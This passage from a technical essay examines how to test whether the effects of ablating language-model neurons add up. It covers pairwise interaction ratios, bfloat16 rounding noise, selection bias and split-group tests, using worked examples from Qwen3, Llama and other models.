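For k neurons this takes 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 runs per prompt. Fifteen neurons make 105 pairs and need 121 runs, and fifty make 1,225 pairs and need 1,276. The second step is necessary because the 350,208 MLP neurons of Qwen3-4B would make about 61 billion pairs, too many to test.

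Ranking components by their single effects can leave out dormant backups, so the test may miss the pairs that interact most. The component with the backup may still make the list, because backups usually compensate only in part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites one study in which the compensation was about 70%.

In an early image classification example, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a small network was trained on the MNIST digits, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and pairs of units in the first hidden layer were ablated. Ablating some pairs did more damage than the sum of their single effects, which Meyes and colleagues interpreted as redundancy. Ablating other pairs helped more than expected. For images of the digit 5, ablating unit 5 raised accuracy by 3.14 percentage points, and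 ablating unit 10 raised it by 0.45. Ablating both raised it by 5.16 points, more than the 3.59 the single effects add up to, so ε is about 0.30. These units share a layer, but the study measured accuracy, which can show interactions even when the logits add up exactly.

### What dividing by the joint effect does

An ε of 0.02 means that the two single effects sum to within 2% of the joint effect. Dividing removes the units, which helps when comparing models whose logits have different scales. But it also makes ε depend on more than the size of the interaction, as these invented pairs show:

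| Δ(i) | Δ(j) | Interaction | Joint effect | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.50 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.05 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | −0.8 | +0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | +0.02 | 1.04 | 0.02 |

A negative interaction gives a higher ε than a positive one of the same size, because it shrinks the denominator. If both single effects are positive, a positive interaction can't raise ε above 1, but a negative one can make it arbitrarily large. Single effects of opposite sign also raise ε, as in the earlier normalisation example.

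The last row is most relevant to the assumption that Liu and colleagues set out to test, that ablating neuron i does not change neuron j's contribution. Ablating i doubles j's effect from 0.02 to 0.04, yet ε is only 0.02 because i accounts for nearly all of the joint effect. Dividing by the smaller of the two single effects would reveal the change, but that ratio becomes unstable when the smaller effect is close to zero.

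*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, divides by the sum of the single effects instead. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the effect of ablating attention heads and a set of MLP components together was 1.806 smaller than the sum, a ratio of −0.237. The same numbers give an ε of about 0.31. The study calls its ratio unstable and bases its conclusion on the undivided interaction, I. Reporting I is sensible because readers who have it and the single effects can calculate any of these ratios, but they can't recover I from an average ε.

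### Results on two models

Liu and colleagues ran the test on the 15 top-ranked neurons in each of four models. Single effects were large enough to measure in two of them and fell below the noise in the others. For the two measurable models, the averages were:

| Model | Size of single effects | ε, same layer | ε, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |

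The average ε in Qwen3-4B was 0.022 ± 0.018 over both kinds of pair. Liu and colleagues took this as confirmation that neuron contributions add up. They also took the fourfold difference in Llama-3.1-8B as confirmation that neurons in the same layer are independent.

The two rows are not directly comparable. For Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues counted only pairs where at least one neuron had a single effect above 0.5. They report no such filter for Llama-3.1-8B, where the average effect was well below 0.5. The filter tends to lower ε because it guarantees one large effect, which usually makes the denominator large, although the other neuron can be as weak as in the last row of the invented table. The filter may also have removed many pairs. If only one of the 15 neurons had an effect above 0.5, 14 pairs would remain, and if three did, 39 would.

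Liu and colleagues give an ε of 0.003 for "the most strongly interacting pair" in Qwen3-4B. This can't be the pair with the largest ε, because 0.003 is below the average ε. They may mean the pair with the largest interaction in logits or the one with the largest joint effect, but in either case 0.003 is not an upper limit on the violations.

The cross-layer result for Llama-3.1-8B is evidence against additivity. For two neurons with the average effect of 0.186 and an ε of 0.259, the interaction is about 0.13 if positive and about −0.08 if negative, so ablating one neuron changes the other's effect by 40 to 70%. The typical pair may be closer to additive, because a few pairs with a joint effect near zero can greatly raise an average of ratios. A median would have been more informative for this reason.

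The same-layer results come mostly from the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the 15 neurons are in the last layer (31), which makes 21 pairs. In Qwen3-4B, six of the top 15 neurons in the published ranking are in the last layer, and they account for 15 of the 18 same-layer pairs before filtering. Only the final normalisation comes between these last-layer neurons and F. Neurons that share a middle layer have many attention and MLP blocks after them, and these measurements provide little evidence about how they interact.

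### Are narrow circuits more additive?

Liu and colleagues estimated ε between layers as one neuron's effect divided by F. They argue that this ratio is negligible in a narrow circuit, one whose effective width, Γ, is much smaller than the number of neurons in the model. Γ is roughly the number of neurons after which ablating more adds little, and it is about 37 in Qwen3-4B.

The estimate instead implies that narrower circuits have larger relative violations. If Γ neurons share F equally, each has an effect of F/Γ, and the estimate becomes ε ≈ 1/Γ. A circuit of 37 neurons would have an ε of about 0.027, and a circuit of five would have 0.2. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of neurons in the model.

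The predicted 0.027 is very close to the 0.026 measured between layers in Qwen3-4B. This could be a coincidence, because the 15 neurons have unequal effects and the filter influenced the average. In a narrow circuit, the effects of single neurons are large enough to measure, which makes the pairwise test possible but does not by itself make the effects additive.

### From pairs to a group of fifty

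Even if every pair passes the test with a low ε, the effects of the whole group may not be additive, because small interactions can accumulate.

Take 50 neurons, each with a single effect of 0.1, for a sum of 5.0. Let each pair have an interaction of 0.004. A pair's joint effect is then 0.204 and its ε is about 0.02, close to the average in Qwen3-4B. If the interactions in all 1,225 pairs are positive, they add 1,225 × 0.004 = 4.9, and the group's joint effect is 9.9, nearly twice the sum. If all are negative, the joint effect is 0.1, and the group appears to do almost nothing. If the signs are random, the interactions typically total about √1,225 × 0.004 = 0.14, under 3% of the sum. These figures leave out interactions among three or more neurons, which a pairwise test doesn't measure.

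| Neurons | Sum of single effects | Pairs | Total interaction, same signs | Typical total, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 105 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1,225 | 4.9 | 0.14 |

For n equal neurons, the error relative to the sum is about (n − 1) × ε if the signs agree, so it grows with the size of the group. If the signs are random, the error is never more than about 1.4 × ε, however large the group is.

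Adding neurons to the circuit doesn't shrink the total interaction if the pairwise interactions have the same sign. Liu and colleagues estimate that ε is 1/50 for 50 equal neurons, which is the value in this example. If twice as many neurons shared the same F, each pair's interaction would be a quarter as large, but there would be four times as many pairs, so the total would still be about as large as F.

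Whether a low ε is reassuring therefore depends on the signs of the interactions, and ε discards them by taking the absolute value.

Liu and colleagues separately checked whether the interactions add up coherently. On 16 prompts, they measured signed interactions between neurons in different layers, using 184 pairs from the top 30 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B (a smaller model than the one in the earlier table) and 43 pairs from the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, they summed the interactions and compared the total with the "single-neuron deficit". They don't define this term, but it presumably means the gap between the group's joint effect and the sum of its single effects. Across prompts, the correlation was 0.20 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.18 in Qwen3-4B. They concluded that the interactions are noisy rather than coherent.

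This is weak evidence. A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not how large they are. If the interactions summed to about 4.9 on every prompt, with a little random variation, the correlation could be zero even though they were perfectly coherent. The average of the signed sums would have been more direct evidence. The sample is also small. With 16 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.20 runs from about −0.33 to 0.63.

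The deficit still needs explaining if the correlation is low. By the Möbius expansion, the gap between a joint effect and the sum of the single effects consists entirely of interactions. Whatever the measured pairs don't explain must come from untested pairs, higher-order interactions or measurement error. Thirty neurons make 435 pairs and twenty make 190, so most pairs went untested.

Liu and colleagues made another measurement in Qwen3-4B that gives more direct evidence about the signs of the interactions. They split their top 50 neurons into groups of 22 and 28, according to the sign of each neuron's direct weight on F. The effect of ablating both groups together was within 12.6% of the sum of their separate effects. There are 616 pairs with one neuron in each group. If all the neurons had equal effects and every pair had an ε of 0.022, the discrepancy would be about 54% if the interactions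 all had the same sign and about 2% if their signs were random. The actual figure lies between these, which suggests that the interactions largely cancel but not completely, although a few strong pairs could produce the same result.

Liu and colleagues' prediction errors also grew with the number of neurons ablated. In Qwen3-4B, the average error was 3.7% for 50 neurons, 6.7% for 200 and 8.6% for 1,000. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured changes exceeded the predictions by 11%, 22% and 37%. The predictions add up each neuron's direct contribution to F, not the measured effect of ablating it alone, so the errors also include indirect effects through later layers.

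### Every subset of twelve neurons

In a small enough group, researchers can measure every subset directly rather than extrapolate from pairs. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and measured the joint effect of each of the 4,096 subsets. He then fitted a line through the origin relating each subset's joint effect to the sum of its single effects. Perfect additivity would make both the slope and R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) equal to 1.

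The first experiment used the capital-city task with zero ablation. The second used questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model must first work out that the main character is Simba. F was the logit of the final answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values on the simpler question of who the main character is.

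| Task and model | R² | Slope | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 of 660 |
| Two facts, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 4 of 726 |
| Two facts, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 7 of 726 |
| Two facts, Gemma-3-1B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11 of 660 |

Twelve neurons make 66 pairs, and Yavuz tested 10 or 11 questions per model. The capital-city neurons are additive as far as any measurement could show. In the second experiment, ablating a subset of neurons together had, on average, about 80% of the sum of their individual effects, even though at most 2% of the pairs counted as interacting.

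The threshold explains how almost every pair can pass while the sum is still about a quarter too high. This is the fifty-neuron problem on a smaller scale, with real data. Yavuz counted a pair as interacting only if its interaction exceeded 5% of the full group's effect or three times the noise floor, whichever was larger. If the whole group has 80% of the predicted effect, the shortfall is a quarter of its actual effect. Spread evenly over 66 pairs, that is about 0.4% per pair, less than a tenth of the threshold.

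Additivity also doesn't show what the neurons represent. The capital-city group passed the usual checks. Ablating random neurons had no effect, and ablating the same 12 neurons lowered F by 24% on ten new questions. But these 12 neurons barely vary from question to question and show no sign of carrying information about the particular question. Their effects can add up very well even if each neuron just pushes towards the right answer by a nearly constant amount. The neurons in the second experiment did respond to the content of the question, and they were less additive. We can't safely connect these two findings, because the experiments also differed in model, type of ablation and numerical precision.

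Yavuz notes that this selection method favours neurons that matter individually, so it may miss neurons that matter only in combination. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly had high gradient-based scores on the same prompts. One such group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an".

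Shilov and colleagues ablated nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers and then tried all 64 subsets of the group. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero if the ablated model's next-token probabilities match the intact model's and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

| Removed from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.06 |
| any one neuron | 0.06–0.07 |
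| the neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| the neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| all six | 4.56 |

Each neuron's single effect is close to zero, so a ranking by single effects would discard all six neurons. Yet removing just two of them raises the divergence by 0.59, almost all of it from the interaction. Part of the excess may come from the measure. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the divergence. That probably isn't enough to explain such a large jump.

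Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Counting answers instead of logits

Many studies report how many answers an ablation changes, because this is easier to interpret than a difference in logits. But this count can show an interaction even when the logits are perfectly additive. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the logit difference is continuous and linear in the logits, whereas accuracy only records whether each answer is right or wrong.

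For example, the right answer might lead by 0.5, 1.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4 logits on five prompts, and by more than 3 on another five. Ablating neuron A lowers every lead by 1.0, ablating neuron B lowers it by 1.5, and ablating both lowers it by 2.5. Ablating A alone flips one answer, ablating B alone flips two, and ablating both flips five. The interaction is therefore +2 and ε is 0.4 when measured in flipped answers, but both are zero when measured in logits.

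The threshold can also create negative interactions. If the right answer led by less than 1.0 on all ten prompts, ablating either neuron alone would flip all ten. Ablating both could flip no more than ten, so the interaction would be 10 − (10 + 10) = −10.

This makes the results from the digit classifier ambiguous. When Meyes and colleagues ablated units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had still recognised after either single ablation. They interpreted this as evidence that both units represent the same features. But additive effects would also cause a misclassification only after the joint ablation for any image whose lead was larger than either effect but smaller than their sum.

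Yavuz's results also suggest that the size of the lead matters. In the second experiment, two separate subsets of neurons could each flip the answer alone in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits, and in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the data, but a threshold would produce this pattern. When the lead is small, many different subsets are enough to overcome it, so the neurons look more interchangeable than they are.

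Geneticists have the same difficulty with epistasis, the interaction between mutations. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* simulates traits with both true interactions and a nonlinear measurement scale, then plots each observed trait against the value predicted by adding the mutations' effects. The nonlinear scale bends the points into a curve because it affects all combinations in the same way, while specific interactions scatter them.

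The same plot would work for neurons, given enough subsets. Yavuz's second experiment had shallow slopes, fairly good fits and few interacting pairs. This pattern may come more from a general flattening that affects all 12 neurons than from special relationships between particular pairs. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line to the 4,096 subsets would help show whether it does.

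## Why the pairwise test fails when single effects are below noise

Liu and colleagues ran the pair test on four models, and in two of them the average single effect was below 0.07 logits. They marked the ε values for these two models as noise. That label may seem odd, because a language model is a fixed function and should always give the same logits for the same prompt.

### Sources of noise in a deterministic model

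Rounding is the most basic source of noise. Many researchers run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading 1. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a logit of 20 either stays the same or changes by at least 0.125.

Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them depends partly on the batch size, the number of prompts it processes together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits in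 a batch of 8 and a batch of 16.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much changing the batch size alters the residual stream at the last prompt token. The table gives the median change relative to the vector's length, and the spacing of each number format.

| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Spacing between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.125 |
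| float16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.016 |
| float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.000002 |

Removing a neuron that writes less than 1% of the residual stream's length therefore alters the stream less than changing the batch size does in bfloat16. Activations at batch sizes 4 and 16 differed by about as much as those at 4 and 8. If activations drifted steadily as batch size grew, the difference between 4 and 16 would have been larger, so Khatri concludes that each batch size acts as an independent draw of rounding noise.

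Yavuz measured the resulting error in the output score by retesting 30 subsets of neurons for each question that needs two facts, with a different batch size and without reusing stored results from earlier tokens. The largest discrepancies were between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model, and he used these as the noise floor. Typical errors are smaller, because the largest of 30 normally distributed errors is usually a little over twice their standard deviation, and the largest of 300 about three times. His threshold for an interaction was at least three times the floor, so a pair could interact by 0.375 logits, or by 1.5 in the noisiest model, without being counted.

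Variation across prompts is a different kind of error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. At that ratio, the average effect over 16 prompts has a standard error of about 12% of the mean. This matters only for conclusions about other prompts, since the average over the 16 tested prompts has no sampling error.

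The replacement activation can add noise too. In resample ablation, researchers usually pick the source prompt at random. If the single and joint ablations take neuron i's replacement from different prompts, the calculated interaction includes the difference between the two replacements. Using the same replacements throughout avoids this.

Changing the rule for replacing activations changes what is measured, and averaging can't remove that difference. Méloux and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twice. They first replaced activations with averages and summed the scores over prompts, then used activations from altered prompts and took the median score. Only 8.6% of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both.

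### How errors combine in an interaction

Suppose each measured value of F has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Write e₀ for the error in the intact run, eᵢ and eⱼ for the errors in the single ablations, and eᵢⱼ for the error in the joint ablation. The errors in the calculated effects are then

error of Δ(i) = e₀ − eᵢ, with variance 2σ²

error of I(i,j) = eᵢ + eⱼ − e₀ − eᵢⱼ, with variance 4σ²

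The interaction has twice the error variance of a single effect, so its standard error is 1.41 times as large. This assumes the four runs have independent errors, which isn't quite realistic because they share all the computation before the first ablated layer. But any error common to all four cancels in both formulas, so σ can stand for the error they don't share.

The interaction is usually also smaller than the single effects. Averaging over n independent measurements divides the variance by n. If the interaction is a fraction r of a single effect, measuring the interaction to the same relative precision therefore takes 2/r² times as many measurements, or 200 times as many for r = 0.1.

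The next table shows how many measurements it takes for an effect to reach two standard errors, assuming σ = 0.1 logits. The first three single effects are the averages Liu and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-2B.

| Single effect | Measurements to detect it | Measurements to detect an interaction one tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.559 | 1 | about 50 |
| 0.069 | 17 | about 3,400 |
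| 0.028 | about 100 | about 20,000 |
| 0.005 | 3,200 | 640,000 |

The relative violation ε behaves worse than the interaction because its denominator, the joint effect, also contains noise. Suppose the neurons have no effect at all, so that every measured effect is pure error. The numerator is then the size of a normal variable with standard deviation 2σ. The denominator is the size of e₀ − eᵢⱼ, which has standard deviation √2σ. These two errors have zero covariance, so they are independent, and

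ε = 2σ|Z₁| / (√2σ|Z₂|) = √2 × |Z₁/Z₂|

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Their ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, whose absolute value has a median of 1. The median of ε is therefore √2, or about 1.41, regardless of the size of σ.

The Cauchy distribution has no finite mean because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. About 9% of these pure-noise pairs have an ε above 10, and a few such pairs can dominate an average. About 4.5% have an ε below 0.1 and look nearly additive. More measurements reduce σ but don't change this distribution unless there is a real effect.

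### Results on two models with small effects

For the two models with small single effects, Liu and colleagues report these averages:

| Model | Size of single effects | ε, same layer | ε, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

These values are about the size that noise produces, but they fit pure noise less well than the label suggests. Three of the four are below the pure-noise median of 1.41, while the average of 105 independent draws from the distribution above would typically be around 5. The 105 pairs share runs, so they aren't fully independent, but real effects in the data are a likelier explanation for the low values.

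The size of the single effects also suggests this. For noise alone to produce average sizes of 0.028 and 0.069, σ would have to be about 0.025 and 0.06 logits after averaging over prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, even if noise caused all of the same-layer ε of 0.064, σ would be only about 0.015 for two neurons with that model's average effect of 0.186. Errors may well be larger in the Qwen models, so this comparison isn't conclusive. With a σ of about 0.015, noise is also unlikely to explain the ε of 0.259 between layers in Llama-3.1-8B, unless those pairs contain much weaker neurons.

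Extreme interaction can also produce an ε near 1. In the earlier table of three functions, ε is exactly 1 for the perfect substitutes and for the two neurons that are both necessary. The averages of 0.91 and 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B could therefore come from noise, strong interactions or both.

A rough comparison with a larger ablation suggests that the neurons interact. The sizes of the 15 single effects in Qwen2.5-7B sum to about 1.0 logit. Ablating the top ten neurons together lowered F by 26%, or about 4 logits, since Liu and colleagues put F at about 16 for this model. That is four times the summed sizes of all 15 single effects, which is more than additive effects could produce. But the numbers come from different experiments, and the results for ten neurons are unstable. In Qwen3-4B, ablating ten neurons lowered F by 56% in one experiment and by 1.8% on another set of prompts.

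### A thousand weak neurons

Distributed circuits, in which many neurons each contribute a little, are the hardest case. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have a true single effect of 0.005 logits, every pair has an interaction of +0.00001, higher-order interactions are zero, and σ is 0.1.

| Quantity | True value | Standard error, one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron's effect | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| One pair's interaction | 0.00001 | 0.20 |
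| Sum of all single effects | 5.0 | – |
| Sum of all pair interactions | 5.0 | – |
| Joint effect of all neurons | 10.0 | 0.14 |

There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so the interactions total about 5 logits, as much as all the single effects together.

The pair test cannot detect any of this. Detecting the interaction of one pair at two standard errors would take about 1.6 billion independent measurements. With only a few measurements, the median estimated ε would be about 1.4, although the true ε of every pair is 0.001. Even with a perfect measurement, most researchers would call a pair with an ε of 0.001 additive.

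Adding up the measured interactions doesn't help either. If the intact model is run once, its error enters every interaction with the same sign, so an error of 0.1 logits grows to about 50,000 in the sum. Even if the intact score and all 1,000 single effects were known exactly, the errors in the joint ablations would add up to about 70 logits, 14 times the total being sought. Ablating the whole group at once avoids this sum and needs only two runs.

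When single effects are below the noise, noise alone can produce a large ε, so a large ε does not show that additivity fails. Undetectable interactions can still double the joint effect, so the test can also miss real violations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that in such cases the test "cannot rule out additivity violations on distributed circuits."

### The selection problem

One response is to test only neurons with measurable single effects, as Liu and colleagues did in Qwen3-4B. This makes ε more stable, but it excludes interactions involving neurons whose single effects are too small to measure.

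For two neurons with equal single effects and a joint effect of D, the definition of the interaction gives

Δ = (D − I) / 2

A larger positive interaction therefore means smaller single effects. With D = 1 and a cut-off of 0.3, the filter works like this:

| Interaction | Single effect of each | ε | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | yes |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
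| +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |
| +0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | no |
| +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | no |

The filter keeps pairs with negative interactions of any size but removes those with large positive ones. It removes redundant neurons because of their redundancy, and additivity fails most badly for these neurons.

This may help explain why negative interactions outweighed positive ones in Yavuz's second experiment. He chose six of his 12 neurons by their measured single effects and the other six by gradient estimates of those effects. Choosing neurons this way could favour negative interactions even if positive ones were common elsewhere in the model.

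Selecting neurons by noisy measurements creates a further bias. Suppose a researcher measures the 1,000 weak neurons once each and keeps the 15 with the largest measured effects. These are mostly the neurons with the largest positive errors, so their measured effects average about 0.26, although the true value is 0.005. The joint effect of two of them, measured in a new run, averages 0.01, so the calculated interaction is about −0.5 even though the neurons don't interact. Measuring the single effects again after the selection removes this bias, but it doesn't recover the redundant neurons that the selection excluded.

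Philosophers of causation call the underlying problem overdetermination. An effect is overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient on its own, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such cases are rare in everyday life but common in neural networks, where the neurons of an MLP layer act simultaneously and some have similar effects. Interventions on single components systematically miss these causes, so the paper suggests searching over sets of components.

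*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) found that two neurons in the same layer (layer 9) of DNABERT-2, a language model trained on DNA, interacted strongly when ablated together. Ablating them separately raised the model's prediction error by only 0.0218 and 0.0064. The study then fitted statistical models to ablations of a ten-neuron group and tested them on held-out combinations. The same pair was the dominant interaction, even though the comparison model could already use a flexible additive formula.

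Redundancy can also involve far more than two neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied models whose feed-forward units compute explicit logical operations. Ablating a unit that distinguishes function words from content words barely changed the next-token predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). Ablating a whole block, however, did more damage than the total from ablating its parts separately. The paper attributes this to training, which spreads each feature over many units so that no single unit is necessary.

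### More prompts

The standard error falls in proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, so going from 16 prompts to 1,600 makes it ten times smaller. Averaging over more prompts helps even when the effect is smaller than the spacing between bfloat16 values. If a true change of 0.005 moves a logit across a rounding boundary on one prompt in 25, and each crossing changes the stored value by 0.125, the average change is still 0.005.

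Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the positive interactions also appeared under resample ablation. But they tested whole layers, whose interactions were 0.1 to 0.2 logits. More prompts would help with moderately weak neurons, such as those in Qwen2.5-7B, but could not provide the 1.6 billion measurements in the example above.

More varied prompts can make single effects smaller. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified the important connections separately for 1,000 prompts with different sentence templates. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, the circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. If a neuron has an effect of 0.05 in one template out of ten and none in the others, its average effect is 0.005. Analysing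 each template separately would recover the larger effect but leave fewer prompts for each estimate.

### Higher precision

Higher precision is the most effective remedy for rounding. Between 16 and 32, adjacent float32 values are about 0.000002 apart, so even the average effect of 0.028 in Qwen3.5-2B spans about 15,000 steps of that size. If rounding was the main source of noise in Liu and colleagues' test, rerunning it in float32 should resolve most of the single effects and many of the interactions. Yavuz had to use float32 for the capital-city task because bfloat16 was too coarse for single neurons.

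An interaction of 0.00001 is still only about five steps, and errors accumulate through the layers. Float64 has roughly twice as many digits, which would be more than enough precision. Float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but covers a smaller range. In Khatri's experiments, Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded that range and its logits became unusable.

Float32 needs moderately more hardware because it doubles the memory for the weights. Khatri had to move the two models with 8 billion parameters to a larger GPU. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues offer LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but performs all computations in float32. Liu and colleagues list working at any precision as an advantage of their scoring method. This may be true for ranking neurons, but a test that subtracts four nearly equal numbers needs more digits.

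Precision does not remove variation across prompts or make the results representative of untested neurons. It also doesn't reduce the number of pairs.

### Second derivatives

A gradient method can estimate an interaction without subtracting the results of four runs. The curvature formula from the earlier section gives the interaction as minus the average of a mixed second derivative over all partial ablations of the two neurons. Automatic differentiation can calculate this derivative directly, which avoids subtracting large logits to find a small interaction, but the calculation still has rounding errors.

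Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed the best-known method of this kind, Integrated Hessians. They noticed that an integrated gradients score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again. The result tells how much input j contributes to the score of input i:

Γ(i,j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ, for i ≠ j, with the derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′)

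Each input also has a term Γ(i,i) for its own effect. All the terms, with each pair counted in both orders, sum to f(x) − f(x′). Janizek and colleagues call this interaction completeness.

Integrating along the path matters because a second derivative at the actual input can miss an interaction. In the Integrated Hessians paper's example, a network gives a high output when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both on, the output is back at its baseline value and the function is flat, so all second derivatives there are zero. Integrated Hessians finds an effect of +5.48 for each input and −5.48 for the interaction in each order. These effects cancel, so ordinary integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero.

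The method can also separate cases that ordinary integrated gradients cannot. For the two saturating functions in the earlier comparison, where every neuron had a score of 0.5, Γ(a,b) is about −0.17 if the neurons are substitutes and +0.17 if both are necessary. ReLU's second derivative is zero away from its corner, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

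Here β controls how sharp the bend is. The values of 0.17 are the limit for a very sharp bend. Models with Swish don't need this replacement.

However, Γ differs from the interaction that an ablation measures. For f = ab with both activations at 1 and a baseline of 0, the second derivative is 1 everywhere and the average of αβ is ¼, so Γ(a,b) = ¼. Adding Γ(b,a) gives ½, while the ablation interaction is −1. The signs differ because Γ describes adding neurons to a baseline, while ablation removes them. The sizes differ because the method assigns part of the product to each neuron's own term. The curvature formula is therefore better for predicting ablations.

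The other limitation is computation. Janizek and colleagues usually needed about 50 points along the path and at most 300, and they timed the method on networks with up to 500 inputs. Qwen3-4B has 350,208 neurons, so its matrix of second derivatives would have about 123 billion entries at every point. A Hessian-vector product avoids storing this matrix. It uses a second backward pass to calculate the weighted sum of each neuron's second derivatives with all the others, for every neuron at once.

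*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses these products to correct gradient estimates of the effects of attention heads. The paper predicts large errors where the second-order term dominates, and uses name completion in Pythia-410M as such a case. In GPT-2 small, the uncorrected estimates for the same task were already accurate.

Applying such products to neurons could reduce the selection problem because they don't require a neuron to have a measurable effect on its own. In the dormant-backup model from Gong and colleagues' proof, the gradient with respect to the backup is zero, but the mixed second derivative with respect to the backup and the primary component is −1. Without integration along a path, the products would still fail to detect perfect substitutes on a flat part of the function. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in a weighted sum over many neurons.

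Using second derivatives doesn't remove variation across prompts, and estimating effects with gradients may increase it. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of first-order gradient scores often exceeded their mean, while for exact effects it was about half the mean. At those levels, estimating a gradient score to the same relative precision takes at least four times as many prompts.

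## Testing groups of neurons instead of pairs

Ablating neurons in large groups adds up effects that are too small to measure one at a time. In the previous section's circuit of 1,000 weak neurons, for example, each neuron had a single effect of 0.005 logits and each pair interacted by 0.00001, while each measured value of F had an error of about 0.1.

### Splitting a circuit in two

Divide the 1,000 neurons into two halves, A and B, and treat each half as if it were one neuron. The interaction between the halves is

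I(A,B) = Δ(A ∪ B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

where A ∪ B is the whole circuit. The single effects in each half sum to 2.5, and the 124,750 pairs inside it add 1.25, so ablating either half alone lowers F by 3.75. Ablating the whole circuit lowers F by 10.0. The interaction is therefore 2.5 logits, which is the sum over the 250,000 pairs with one neuron in each half. Four runs measure it with a standard error of 0.2, so it stands out clearly.

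A full test goes like this:

1. Fix the prompts, the output score and the type of ablation.
2. Measure F several times with the model intact and several times with the whole circuit ablated.
3. Split the circuit at random into equal halves, ablate each half alone, and compute I(A,B).
4. Repeat step 3 with, say, 20 different splits, and report the average with its sign, as well as the spread.
5. Do the same for random groups of neurons that match the circuit.

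Step 2 needs several runs because every split reuses the same two values. With one run of each, averaging over 20 splits would only reduce the standard error from 0.2 to 0.145.

The random groups in step 5 show whether the interaction is special to the circuit or appears whenever a model loses that many neurons. They should match the circuit in number of neurons, in layers and in the size of the vectors removed. A random group that writes very little to the residual stream would look additive just because removing it hardly changes anything. Gong and colleagues used a similar control in the indirect-object task, a random set of heads matched in size.

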